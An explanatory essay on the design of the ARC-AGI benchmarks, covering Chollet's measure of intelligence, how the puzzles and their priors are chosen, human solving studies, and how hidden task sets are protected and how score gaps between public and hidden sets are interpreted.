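# The design of the ARC benchmark as a test of abstraction and reasoning

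## What Chollet's definition of intelligence demands of a test

In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to work out the unstated rule that turns each input into its output, then draw the output for a new input. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of 1,000 of these puzzles, in 2019 and made 800 of them public. The collection is now called ARC-AGI-1 because it has two successors: ARC-AGI-2 (2025), which keeps the grids, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026), which replaces them with interactive games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs the series and its competitions. AI systems made little progress on the original puzzles for years, but reasoning models have since nearly saturated them,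 as *PotARCin* (2026) notes.

The ARC puzzles grew out of Chollet's objection to how AI researchers measured progress, which was mostly by skill at a fixed task such as chess or Go. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a developer can give a system as much of that skill as they like, for example by writing the knowledge in by hand. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the people who studied it afterwards learned how to build a chess program and little about thinking.

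The other way is to add training data. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and, for anything new, returns the response to the nearest stored situation. A dense enough table would play any video game well but have almost no ability to handle anything different. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. After 45,000 years' worth of play, it beat top human players, but only at a restricted version with 16 of the game's 100-odd characters. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found strategies that reliably beat it.

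In people, skill is fairly reliable evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it. A machine may play well without having used any such ability.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand (its priors), what it received while learning (its experience) and how far the tasks went beyond both. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

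The "range of tasks" matters because no learner is efficient at everything. People are good at finding short routes through a handful of points, but when experimenters ask for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest point next. Chollet concludes that a test must specify its range of tasks, and he picks tasks that humans can do. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, reject this restriction. They argue that a tester can set any goal in any simulated world, as long as someone can measure how well the system achieved it. They may be right, but people may not be able to understand such worlds or take the test, and Chollet wanted to compare machines with people.

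### The formula

Leaving aside a weight for how much one values each task, a single task contributes the following to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full measure averages this over all the tasks in the range and over the system's possible courses of training. A learner that only sometimes reaches the required skill therefore gets a lower value.

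Skill is how well the system's finished solution performs on new cases of the task. The other three terms come from algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that measures the information in an object by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. The theory also measures the information in one object relative to another, as the length of the shortest program that outputs the first when given the second as input. If the second object is a nearly correct version of the first, for example, that program needs only a few bits to describe the edits. Chollet expresses all three terms as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

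Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies. Only relevant knowledge counts, so facts that have no bearing on the task add almost nothing to a system's priors. Experience is the fraction that the training data could supply, added up step by step and counting only what is relevant and still new to the learner. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten of a hundred examples, the other ninety add nothing to its experience, whereas all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them.

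Generalization difficulty is the fraction of a task's solution still missing when one has both the starting system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. (Chollet describes it as the fraction "explained by" these, but his formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained.) He illustrates the idea with points on a line. Suppose the training examples are −0.75, labeled false, and 0.15, labeled true. A very short program that fits both is "true if above zero". It fails on a new point, −0.1, whose label is true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. If the shortest program that fits the training examples also works on new ones, the task has no generalization difficulty, and solving it adds nothing to the measure of intelligence.

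Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Two systems solve the same task equally well, and its shortest solution is 100 bits long. System A starts with 20 relevant bits and learns 30 more from the examples, which leaves 50 unexplained. Its generalization difficulty is 0.5, its priors and experience come to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the ratio is 1. System B has 80 bits built in and learns 10, which leaves 10. Its ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. A skill test would rank the two as equals, but by the formula A's contribution is nine times B's. (The shares add up to 100 bits here to keep the arithmetic easy. The definitions don't require it.)

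### How far beyond the examples, and beyond whose examples

Chollet sorts generalization by how much new situations differ from earlier ones. Local generalization, or robustness, means handling new cases of a familiar task, as when a program that has learned from many photographs of cats and dogs sorts photographs it has not seen. Broad generalization, or flexibility, means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. An example would be a household robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything earlier. Only humans, and possibly some other animals, are known to do this. Chollet designed ARC to test broad generalization. All the puzzles use grids and draw on the same few basic notions, but each has its own rule.

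Even a task that is new to a program is a poor test if the programmer anticipated it. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. In Chollet's view, the programmer had solved them by working out the general form of the problem and coding the solution. A given question might still have been new to the program, so a measure based only on the system's own history would give the program credit.

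Chollet asks for developer-aware generalization, which is success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers knew in advance. This treats the developers as part of the system. For the same reason, his calculation of generalization difficulty takes the starting system into account, since any help the developers build in reduces the difficulty that remains.

Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem if developers know the list. New levels of a video game don't solve it either if the level generator is public, because developers can generate as much training data as they want. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation still applies the principle by reserving the official leaderboard for general-purpose systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark.

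### The requirements, and ARC's answer to each

Chollet used these arguments to draw up a list of what an ideal benchmark should do. The five goals he set for ARC cover most of that list.

| An ideal benchmark should | ARC's stated goal | Feature meant to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what its scores predict outside the test (validity) | None | None in 2019 |
| Give different researchers the same result (reliability) | None | A fixed set of tasks, with all-or-nothing marking |
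| Measure broad abilities, and quantify or at least describe the generalization involved | Measure a "broad" form of generalization | Abstract rules that the solver must grasp from about three demonstration pairs |
| Contain no evaluation task that the system or its developers know in advance | Measure developer-aware generalization | A different rule for every task, and some tasks that Chollet kept private |
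| Control experience, so that nobody can buy a score with unlimited data | Control experience quantitatively | A fixed set of demonstration pairs per task, and mostly handmade tasks that are hard to mass-produce |
| List every prior it assumes | Describe the complete set of priors, and keep it close to what humans have innately | A written list drawn from Core Knowledge, the basic notions of objects, goals, number and space that humans have at or soon after birth |
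| Be fair to humans and machines, with a human-sized amount of practice | Stay close in format to human intelligence tests | Wordless grids that people can solve without training |

The empty cells in the first row reflect a gap in the evidence. Chollet expected that a program able to solve ARC at human level would be useful across a wide range of human tasks, but he called the claim highly speculative and listed the missing evidence among ARC's weaknesses. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Gurevich's *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) reports a related objection to the definition itself from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who grants that Chollet has a model but asks what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Studies of what ARC scores predict would be one way to answer.

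### From the formula to a score

To turn Chollet's definition into a test, ARC had to replace many quantities that can't be measured with ones that can. No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for a given output, and the logician Gurevich points out in his critique that none can even approximate it to within a fixed margin. Chollet had hoped that approximations would become available as programs for solving ARC improved. Such a program does give an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, but in general nobody can tell how close that bound is to the true length. This uncertainty affects generalization difficulty, which is a ratio of two such lengths.

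Gurevich's second objection is that a task's difficulty can depend heavily on the programming language in which one counts the bits. Theorists usually treat the choice of language as harmless because it changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can greatly change a ratio. Take a task where the missing part of the solution is 1 bit and the whole solution is 100 bits, so that the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, which is almost 1.

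Applying the same shift to systems A and B above reduces A's lead from a factor of nine to about 1.8. Gurevich accepts that agreeing on one language would solve the problem in principle, but Chollet doesn't name one.

Gurevich concludes that Chollet drew inspiration from the theory, though his approach doesn't really rest on it. This seems right, but it weakens ARC less than one might expect, because Chollet offered the formula as a guide for research and ARC's scoring uses no part of it.

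In practice, Chollet tried to hold the formula's denominator constant. Every solver gets the same demonstration pairs for a task. *PotARCin* identifies these pairs as the experience and the rule the solver infers from them as the skill. The tasks require only the priors on the list. The score is the share of evaluation tasks for which the solver produces exactly the right output. If two solvers start with the same relevant knowledge, the one with the higher score has gained more skill from the same priors and experience, so the score ranks them by efficiency.

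It is doubtful that this condition holds. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* states that restricting the tasks to Core Knowledge puts humans and machines on a comparable footing. But the restriction limits only the knowledge a task requires, and a solver may have much more. In 2019 Chollet advised against using a test of this kind on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, but the score cannot enforce this. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) observes that ARC requires solvers to be economical with data but not with priors or computation. The score also doesn't control for experience. Pfister and Jud point out that it ignores the resources used in earlier training, and that some entrants in the 2024 competition had trained on large numbers of artificial ARC tasks.

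Similar scores on ARC-AGI-1 can come from systems with very different priors and experience. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, reached about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) also reports 20% for CompressARC, a tiny neural network that starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists 21.2% for Claude 3.7, a large language model trained on a vast amount of text. The three systems faced different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

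Chollet conceded in 2019 that he had no measure of generalization difficulty, which is in the formula's numerator, for either single tasks or the evaluation set. He planned to estimate it from how well people did, but in the meantime every solved task counts the same.

The object-centric system of 2023 looks for short descriptions that reproduce a task's demonstration pairs. When it found one, the description also gave the right answer on the test input in 94 of 102 training tasks (92%) and 23 of 32 evaluation tasks (72%), so the evaluation tasks do seem to require more generalization. But in most of the tasks that the system could fit, a short rule for the examples also worked on the test, and by Chollet's formula such tasks have little or no generalization difficulty. The tasks it could fit were probably the easier ones, and its descriptions may not have been the shortest possible. Even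 so, part of what makes an ARC task hard may be finding any rule that fits the examples, which is different from generalization difficulty.

The ARC score therefore measures skill at unfamiliar tasks with very little data per task, rather than efficiency. It becomes evidence about efficiency only when one also knows what knowledge and experience the solver started with. Chollet and colleagues came close to acknowledging this in their 2026 report, where they hoped that ARC-AGI-3, which compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, would allow a formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency "for the first time". ARC Prize has also reported cost alongside accuracy since ARC-AGI-2. That helps, but cost mostly reflects computation, which Chollet's formula leaves out.

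Chollet sketched a more direct measure in 2019. The solver would keep requesting new examples of a task, answering them and learning whether it was right, until it was reliably correct. Its score would be the amount of feedback it needed. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) built something close to this in *Continual-ARC*. A learner has a budget of 16 points and loses one for each demonstration or wrong answer, or all 16 if it fails. They also ran each learner with its memory wiped before every puzzle, so they could subtract what it could already do.

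In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, stored a program for each task it met. On fresh examples of those tasks, the stored programs cut the feedback the model used by 65%. On new tasks the reduction was 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. An ordinary test of skill on the familiar tasks would have shown the improvement but not its failure to carry over to new tasks.

A drawback of the design is that it needs a program that can generate endless new examples of each task. Chollet warns against such tasks in his own list, because developers can train on the output. Lenton and colleagues deal with this by checking outside submissions on 50 new rules that only they have seen.

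## How the tasks are written

Every ARC task has the same format. In the 2019 collection, tasks have an average of 3.3 demonstration pairs and usually one test input, though some have two or three. A grid can be any size from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colors. The median grid is 9 cells high and 10 wide.

The solver chooses the output grid's height and width, then the color of every cell. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, and a task with two test inputs counts as solved only if both answers are right. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test input, with no feedback except "correct" or "incorrect". The limit is now two, according to the 2026 competition report by Chollet and colleagues.

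People see each grid as colored squares, but the data files store it as rows of integers. ARC Prize lets developers choose which color stands for each integer, so no task can depend on a color's meaning, such as red for "stop".

### What the solver needs to know already

Learning a rule from three examples requires some assumptions about which rules are likely. Chollet wanted ARC to rely only on assumptions that all people share. He took them from Core Knowledge, a theory that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke developed from research on infants and animals, and sorted them into four groups.

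Objectness is the ability to see a grid as a set of things that hold together, continue to exist when something covers them, and affect each other by touching. In one task, a red shape slides toward a blue one until they touch.

Goal-directedness is the expectation that some things act with a purpose. In one task, a line turns whenever it hits an obstacle and so reaches a target by an efficient route. Chollet thought a solver might not need this prior, since the grids don't show time passing and one can describe the path without attributing a purpose to the line.

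Tasks involving numbers and counting require comparing, sorting, adding and subtracting quantities, nearly all below ten. A typical puzzle contains several kinds of shape, and the solver must return the most common kind.

Basic geometry and topology include lines, rotations, changes of scale, and the difference between inside and outside. Many tasks that use these concepts involve symmetry, such as filling in the missing part of a symmetrical pattern.

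Chollet excluded language, facts about the world, pictures of real objects, and learned symbols such as arrows from the tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* also bans digits, letters, and conventions such as green for "go".

The purpose of the restriction is to make comparisons fair. A puzzle in written English would be harder for a person who doesn't know English and for a machine that hasn't trained on large amounts of text, as ARC Prize points out, and neither failure would reveal anything about their ability to learn. (As the previous section explained, the restriction doesn't stop a machine from bringing extra knowledge.)

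### A worked example

In this invented task, the letters stand for red, blue, green and yellow, and the dots are black cells. Each output is a single colored cell.

```
Demonstration 1    Demonstration 2    Demonstration 3    Test input

. . . . .          G . . . .          . . . . .          G G . Y Y
R R . . .          G . . Y .          B . . R R          . . . Y Y
R R . . B          G . . Y .          . . . R R          G G . . .
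. . . . .          . . . . .          . . . . .          . . . G .

Output: R          Output: G          Output: R          Output: ?
```

The first two demonstrations fit both "return the color of the largest object" and "return the color of the leftmost object". In the third, the leftmost object is blue and the largest is red. The output is red, so the "leftmost" rule is wrong. If the largest object had been on the left again, the third demonstration would also have fit both rules. Three demonstrations can be enough, but only if the task's author picks them to distinguish between the rules a solver is likely to consider.

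The solver needs a concept of objects to group touching cells of one color and to treat black as background. A program that only counted cells would return black every time. The solver also needs a sense of number to compare sizes and some geometry to think of "leftmost".

Shared priors also limit how many rules seem plausible. For example, the rule "red if there is any red, otherwise green" fits all three demonstrations and gives green for the test input, but few people would think of it.

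A more tempting reading, "return the color that covers the most cells, ignoring black", also fits all three demonstrations. In the test input, the largest object is the yellow block of four cells, but green covers five cells in three separate pieces. Someone who has understood almost everything might therefore answer green. If they learn that this is wrong, they can look for another reading and answer yellow. Chollet allowed several attempts because some tasks may be slightly ambiguous and because people make mistakes when drawing their answers.

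Extra attempts also make guessing easier. The test input here has only two colors apart from black, so a solver that understood nothing could try both. Larger outputs prevent this, because a solver that knows the output is a 3×3 grid still has a billion ways to color it.

Real ARC tasks can be ambiguous too. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 of the public training tasks to 260 people and looked for identical wrong answers. One task was to complete a rotating pattern. In the larger of two experiments, 54 people got it right the first time, but three wrong answers were together more common. Shared errors like these suggest that the demonstrations supported another rule. A solver may fail such a task because it generalized differently from the task's author, rather than because it failed to generalize.

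### Why most of the tasks are handmade

Each task has a different rule, so a solver can't succeed by reusing a rule it has already learned. According to *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021), Chollet designed all the tasks himself, sometimes with help from simple programs.

Chollet objects to generating the tasks with a single program, though that would have been quicker. The test's designer would have to write the program, so it would presumably be fairly simple. A developer who worked out how it makes tasks could then write a solver for all of them, but as with ANALOGY, the developer would have done the thinking rather than the solver.

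Chollet had in mind the C-Test, an earlier intelligence test by the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo. A program generates series of letters such as a, d, g, j, and test-takers give the next letter. Puzzles that are built systematically can rely on a small set of rules. The puzzle set in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* has 40, each of which applies a relation, such as "goes up by one", to an attribute, such as size. A developer who had the list could write a program that checks all 40.

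That set is a simplified version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, the IQ test that ARC most resembles. Each Raven's puzzle is a 3×3 grid of pictures with the last one missing, which the test-taker picks from eight options. Both tests require people to find a rule without words. But in Raven's a blind guess is right one time in eight, and a test-taker can compare the options instead of working out the answer. Ahn and colleagues add that programs often do well on such puzzles after extensive training, by picking up statistical regularities in the puzzle set. In ARC, test-takers draw their answers, which makes guessing much harder and shows what rule a person had in mind when they got it wrong.

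Chollet listed several drawbacks of writing tasks by hand. It is slow, it makes difficulty hard to control, and it may produce less variety than the author intends. He suspected that many of the 1,000 tasks overlapped in their concepts. One person's habits also shape the tasks, much as a generator's rules do, though they are much harder to reverse-engineer than a short program. There is therefore a strong case for writing tasks by hand rather than using a simple, fixed generator, but doing so doesn't guarantee that the tasks really differ from each other.

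The later benchmarks check for redundant tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that reviewers for ARC-AGI-2 compared the tasks side by side and treated two as redundant if they judged that one program would probably solve both. *ARC-AGI-3* uses a more formal test for its games: two are too similar if a single program can play both and is no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This standard is lenient because it catches only games that are nearly duplicates. If the separate solutions are equally long, for example, the shared program must be no longer than one of them for the games to count as too similar.

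### Whether people can solve them

In 2019, Chollet had little evidence that people could solve the tasks. Three people with high IQs tried them without communicating, and each task was solved by at least one of them. Two people later tested the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, according to Chollet and colleagues. These results show that the tasks are possible, but results from five people, at least three of them chosen for high ability, are little evidence of how the general public would do.

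Psychologists at New York University ran the first larger studies. Johnson and colleagues recruited 95 online workers and gave each of them ten tasks from a pool of 40. The pool came from the public training set and included only tasks with fairly small outputs. On average, people solved 83.8% of the tasks within three attempts, though the hardest task was solved by 38.1% of those who tried it.

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) extended this to all 800 public tasks. They recruited 1,729 online workers and gave most of them five tasks each, so an average of ten or more people tried each task. The average success rate within three attempts was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks, which are harder. About a quarter of the people assigned evaluation tasks left before finishing. Counting all their missing answers as failures lowers the evaluation average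 to 55.9%, and counting them as successes raises it to 68.9%.

Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person. This measures what a group can do, not how well individuals do. A typical person failed about a third of the evaluation tasks, and only 22 of those 400 tasks were solved by everyone who tried them. About a third of people solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none.

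LeGris and colleagues argue that the group result is the better guide to human ability, because the individual averages depend on things like pay and motivation. That is reasonable if the question is whether human intelligence can solve the tasks. But the individual average is fairer for comparing people with a single AI system, because ten people with three attempts each can submit thirty answers to a task, while the system may submit only two or three.

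In the same study, people's success rate on the evaluation tasks rose from 47.8% after one attempt to 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. The later limit of two attempts therefore lowers people's success rate by only about four points.

Chollet and colleagues tested people on the candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 because they had no consistent human results for ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks. They brought 407 people from varied professions into a supervised room and paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. A candidate task could go forward only if at least two people each solved one or more of its test inputs within two attempts. In the final benchmark, at least two people had solved each task, and 66% of attempts at a test pair succeeded, compared with 62% across all candidates, including the rejected ones.

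People therefore solved every task partly because of how the testers chose the tasks. This result also doesn't mean that most people can solve each one. Suppose only one person in five can solve a certain task. If ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is about 62%, so a task that most people fail would pass more often than not. If only two people try it, both have to succeed, and the chance falls to 4%. Between two and ten people attempted each task in the final set, so the rule was much stricter for some tasks than for others.

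*ARC-AGI-3* keeps the two-person minimum but fixes the number of testers at ten per game. The foundation tried out 414 candidate games and kept 135. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of them means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game.

### Whether the priors are really innate

Chollet conceded in 2019 that nobody knows exactly what knowledge people are born with, and that it was unclear whether ARC captured it correctly. He expected the list of innate knowledge to be short because evolution can pass on only a little information through genes, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish which notions belong on the list. As *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) notes, Spelke and her colleague Katherine Kinzler also considered a fifth system, for social knowledge, which isn't one of Chollet's four groups.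 The list in *ARC-AGI-3* has a separate entry for basic physics and none for counting.

A more practical objection is that the people in these studies were adults with years of experience with pictures, screens and puzzles. When Johnson and colleagues asked participants to describe the rules they had found, some used words like "tetris", "flower" and "vessel", and a couple called a colored cell next to a block its "tail". The researchers concluded that people may owe part of their speed and flexibility to concepts they already have beyond the priors on Chollet's list.

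Human results provide some evidence that the tasks don't depend on specialized training. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's success and their occupation or self-reported experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles. Practice on ARC itself doesn't seem to help much either. As participants in the larger experiment by Ahn and colleagues worked through as many as 75 tasks, they began their answers sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. However, fatigue from two hours of puzzles may have hidden some learning.

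This is good evidence that ARC doesn't reward special expertise, but much weaker evidence that the tasks need only innate knowledge, because it can't rule out the effect of experience that all the participants shared. In that experiment, 98% of the participants were native English speakers, and they had an average of 15 years of education. Tests of young children, or of adults with little schooling, would be more informative.

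Chollet and colleagues now make the weaker claim that children typically acquire these notions before the age of four and that all humans share them. This is enough for a fair comparison between people, but a comparison with a machine is harder to defend. An adult with a lifetime of visual experience sees a red square at a glance, while a program that starts with rows of integers has to compute which cells touch. Some of the human lead over early ARC programs may therefore have come from prior experience, which Chollet's own formula would count against the humans.

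## How the evaluation tasks are kept hidden

A developer who has seen a puzzle can write its solution into the program, so a test of developer-aware generalization has to keep its tasks hidden. As an extreme example, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program for *ARC-AGI-3* that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players, but would be useless on a game for which it had no human moves to replay.

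Developers can also fit a program to the evaluation tasks without meaning to. Someone who has browsed the tasks will tend to build in the operations those tasks need. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* warns developers not to look at the public evaluation tasks or keep adjusting a program according to its score on them. Repeated adjustment fits the program to the tasks even if the developer never sees them.

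### The sets

The public training tasks show developers the format and introduce the Core Knowledge priors, and developers can measure their own progress on the public evaluation tasks. Official scores come from unpublished tasks because nobody can check whether a developer has followed the guide's advice. ARC Prize sends the semi-private tasks to commercial models and reserves the private ones for competition programs that run offline.

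| Version | Public training | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 | 400 | 400 | none | 200 |
| ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 (or 400) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games) | none | 25, for demonstration only | 55 | 55 |

It isn't clear where the 100 semi-private tasks of 2024 came from. The simplest explanation is that ARC Prize split the original 200. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) still counts 1,000 tasks in total, which would be too few if 100 new ones had been added. It also says that all the competitions up to then had used the same 100 private tasks, so another 100 should have been available. However, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* labels the semi-private set "NEW!", and the ARC-AGI-2 paper by Chollet and colleagues calls it a "further" set. Both descriptions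 could still fit a new set made up of old tasks.

The accounts also differ on the size of the ARC-AGI-2 training set. Chollet and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition lists 400 tasks, all from ARC-AGI-1, while the guide lists 1,000. The larger number is probably right, because the guide also lists 1,120 tasks in the public collection, which equals 1,000 training tasks plus the 120 public evaluation tasks.

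Earlier versions of ARC made most of their tasks public, but ARC-AGI-3 has no training set and keeps more than four-fifths of its games hidden. The foundation's official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games.

### Who can run what

Competition programs run on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. In 2024 each program could run for up to 12 hours on a single graphics processor, with no internet connection. Working offline keeps the tasks private because a program can't send them anywhere. ARC Prize also limited each entry to about $10 worth of computing, to stop entrants from solving tasks by searching through enormous numbers of possible programs.

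Offline programs have since improved greatly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the latest competition. The best reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

Most commercial models run only on their owners' servers, so testing one requires sending the tasks to those servers. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires zero-data-retention agreements, under which the company may not store the tasks. The foundation also disables web search, since a search could put a task on the internet. It generally accepts only commercial services with revenue above $10 million a month, reasoning that companies with many customers are under pressure to make models that do well on more than one benchmark.

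Each published score comes from a single run, which may cost no more than $10,000, though this cap isn't absolute in practice. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games at a cost of $26,000.

Independent researchers can have their programs tested on the semi-private tasks too, if they publish the code and ARC Prize selects it. Staff first check that the code doesn't record the tasks or contact unknown services, then run it themselves with the hidden tasks in place of the public ones. ARC Prize's donors include AI companies, but the foundation says no donor gets privileged access to the hidden sets.

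### The Claude Fable 5 case

The data-retention rule kept the foundation from getting an important result in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required users to let it keep the data they sent to the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms but offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

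It is unclear how the dispute ended, and no later settlement or verified score has come to light. In late July, ARC Prize posted that "Fable-class" models had scored about 20% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, a result listed in the references of *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Testing a model on the public games does not expose the hidden ones. At about the same time, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gave the previous record as 7.8%, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that Fable 5 still had no verified score on the hidden games.

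ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified scores for another Anthropic model on July 24, so the foundation was still testing some of the company's models.

Refusing the test seems to have been right, because if Anthropic had kept a copy of the semi-private tasks, every later score by one of its models would have been open to doubt. The public score is a poor substitute, since scores on the two sets can be quite different. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

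### How secrecy wears out

The answers to the public tasks are on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, along with programs that solve many of them. As ARC Prize points out, companies train many language models on GitHub data, so a model may have seen the answers to the public evaluation tasks. Counting only scores on unpublished tasks avoids this problem. But models can still learn what ARC tasks are generally like, so the designers of ARC-AGI-3 made its hidden games unlike the public ones.

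The semi-private tasks have a different weakness, since ARC Prize exposes them to outside companies whenever it tests their models. Its agreements with them reduce the risk but depend on trust. The foundation therefore releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, to shift attention to new tasks before the old ones have had too much exposure.

ARC Prize monitors the gap between scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers and models can prepare for the public tasks, so scores on them are more likely to be inflated. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

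A small gap between public and semi-private scores is a useful warning sign that the hidden tasks have leaked, except when scores are close to 100%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, so its public score could be at most 2.5 points higher, whether or not the tasks had leaked. If the hidden tasks are easier than the public ones, as ARC Prize now says of ARC-AGI-3, a leak would widen the gap instead.

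Even the fully private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 leaked some information through their reported scores. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the four competitions from 2020 to 2024 reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits of information. It usually carries much less, because a developer who has changed one detail of a program can largely predict the new score.

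Even a little information can mislead if a team keeps only its best result. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a program, each of which would solve 30% of such tasks in the long run. On a set of 100 tasks, luck gives the scores a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the scores are independent, the best of the 20 will average about 39%, almost 9 points too high, without the team having made any progress. Real versions of one program mostly solve the same tasks, so the effect would be smaller.

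ARC-AGI-2 uses separate sets of hidden tasks. Entrants see their scores on the semi-private set during the competition, and the private set decides the final result, so a program that has merely adapted to the semi-private tasks gains no advantage in the final ranking. However, the semi-private set now becomes less reliable as a test through two uses, the competition, which drew 15,154 entries in 2025 alone, and ARC Prize's testing of commercial models.

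The repeated scoring probably had little effect on the 2024 result. The winning team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5% on the private tasks, which were used for feedback during the competition. Chollet and colleagues list the team at 56% on the semi-private tasks, which were not used for feedback. A program that had adapted strongly to the private tasks should have done worse on the semi-private ones. This is only one team, though, and with 100 tasks in each set, chance could hide a difference of several points.

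### What a gap between sets means

The program that won the 2020 competition scored 39% on the 400 public evaluation tasks. When ARC Prize ran it on the 100 semi-private tasks in 2024, it scored 17%. To see whether luck could explain the difference, we can treat each set as a random sample from a larger pool of equally hard tasks. If a program solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error, or typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n).

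- Public tasks: √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 400) = 2.4 points
- Semi-private tasks: √(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 100) = 3.8 points
- Difference between the two: √(2.4² + 3.8²) = 4.5 points

The 22-point gap is 4.9 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. The results of the same calculation are more mixed for the other systems that ARC Prize tested on both sets in 2024.

| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
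|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 winner | 39% | 17% | 22 | 4.9 |
| Akyürek's team | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 | 1.7 |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3 | 0.7 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 | −0.2 |

ARC Prize suggested four possible causes for such gaps: the small size of the sets, models that had trained on the answers, programs fitted to the public tasks, and unequal difficulty. For the 2020 winner, the calculation rules out the small size of the sets. Training on the answers doesn't apply, because the program searches through hand-written operations and doesn't learn from GitHub. But its developer could study the public tasks when choosing the operations, so overfitting is a plausible cause. A difference in difficulty is also plausible.

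Systems probably score higher on the public tasks partly because those tasks are easier. Seven of the eight systems did better on them, including general-purpose models not built for ARC. GPT-4o's gap was only 4 points, but that was nearly half of its score. The general-purpose models may have seen the public answers in training. The 2020 program could not have, but it also did better on the public tasks, as we would expect if they were easier.

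Greenblatt's result makes it hard to attribute the whole 22-point gap to difficulty. His system, which uses GPT-4o to write and revise programs, scored about the same on both sets. Even allowing for chance, that would be unlikely if the public tasks were easier by much more than ten points. The public tasks may suit brute-force search better than they suit a language model, in which case the difference in difficulty would depend on the type of system. Overfitting still seems likely to account for a good part of the 2020 program's gap, though we can't tell how much from these scores.

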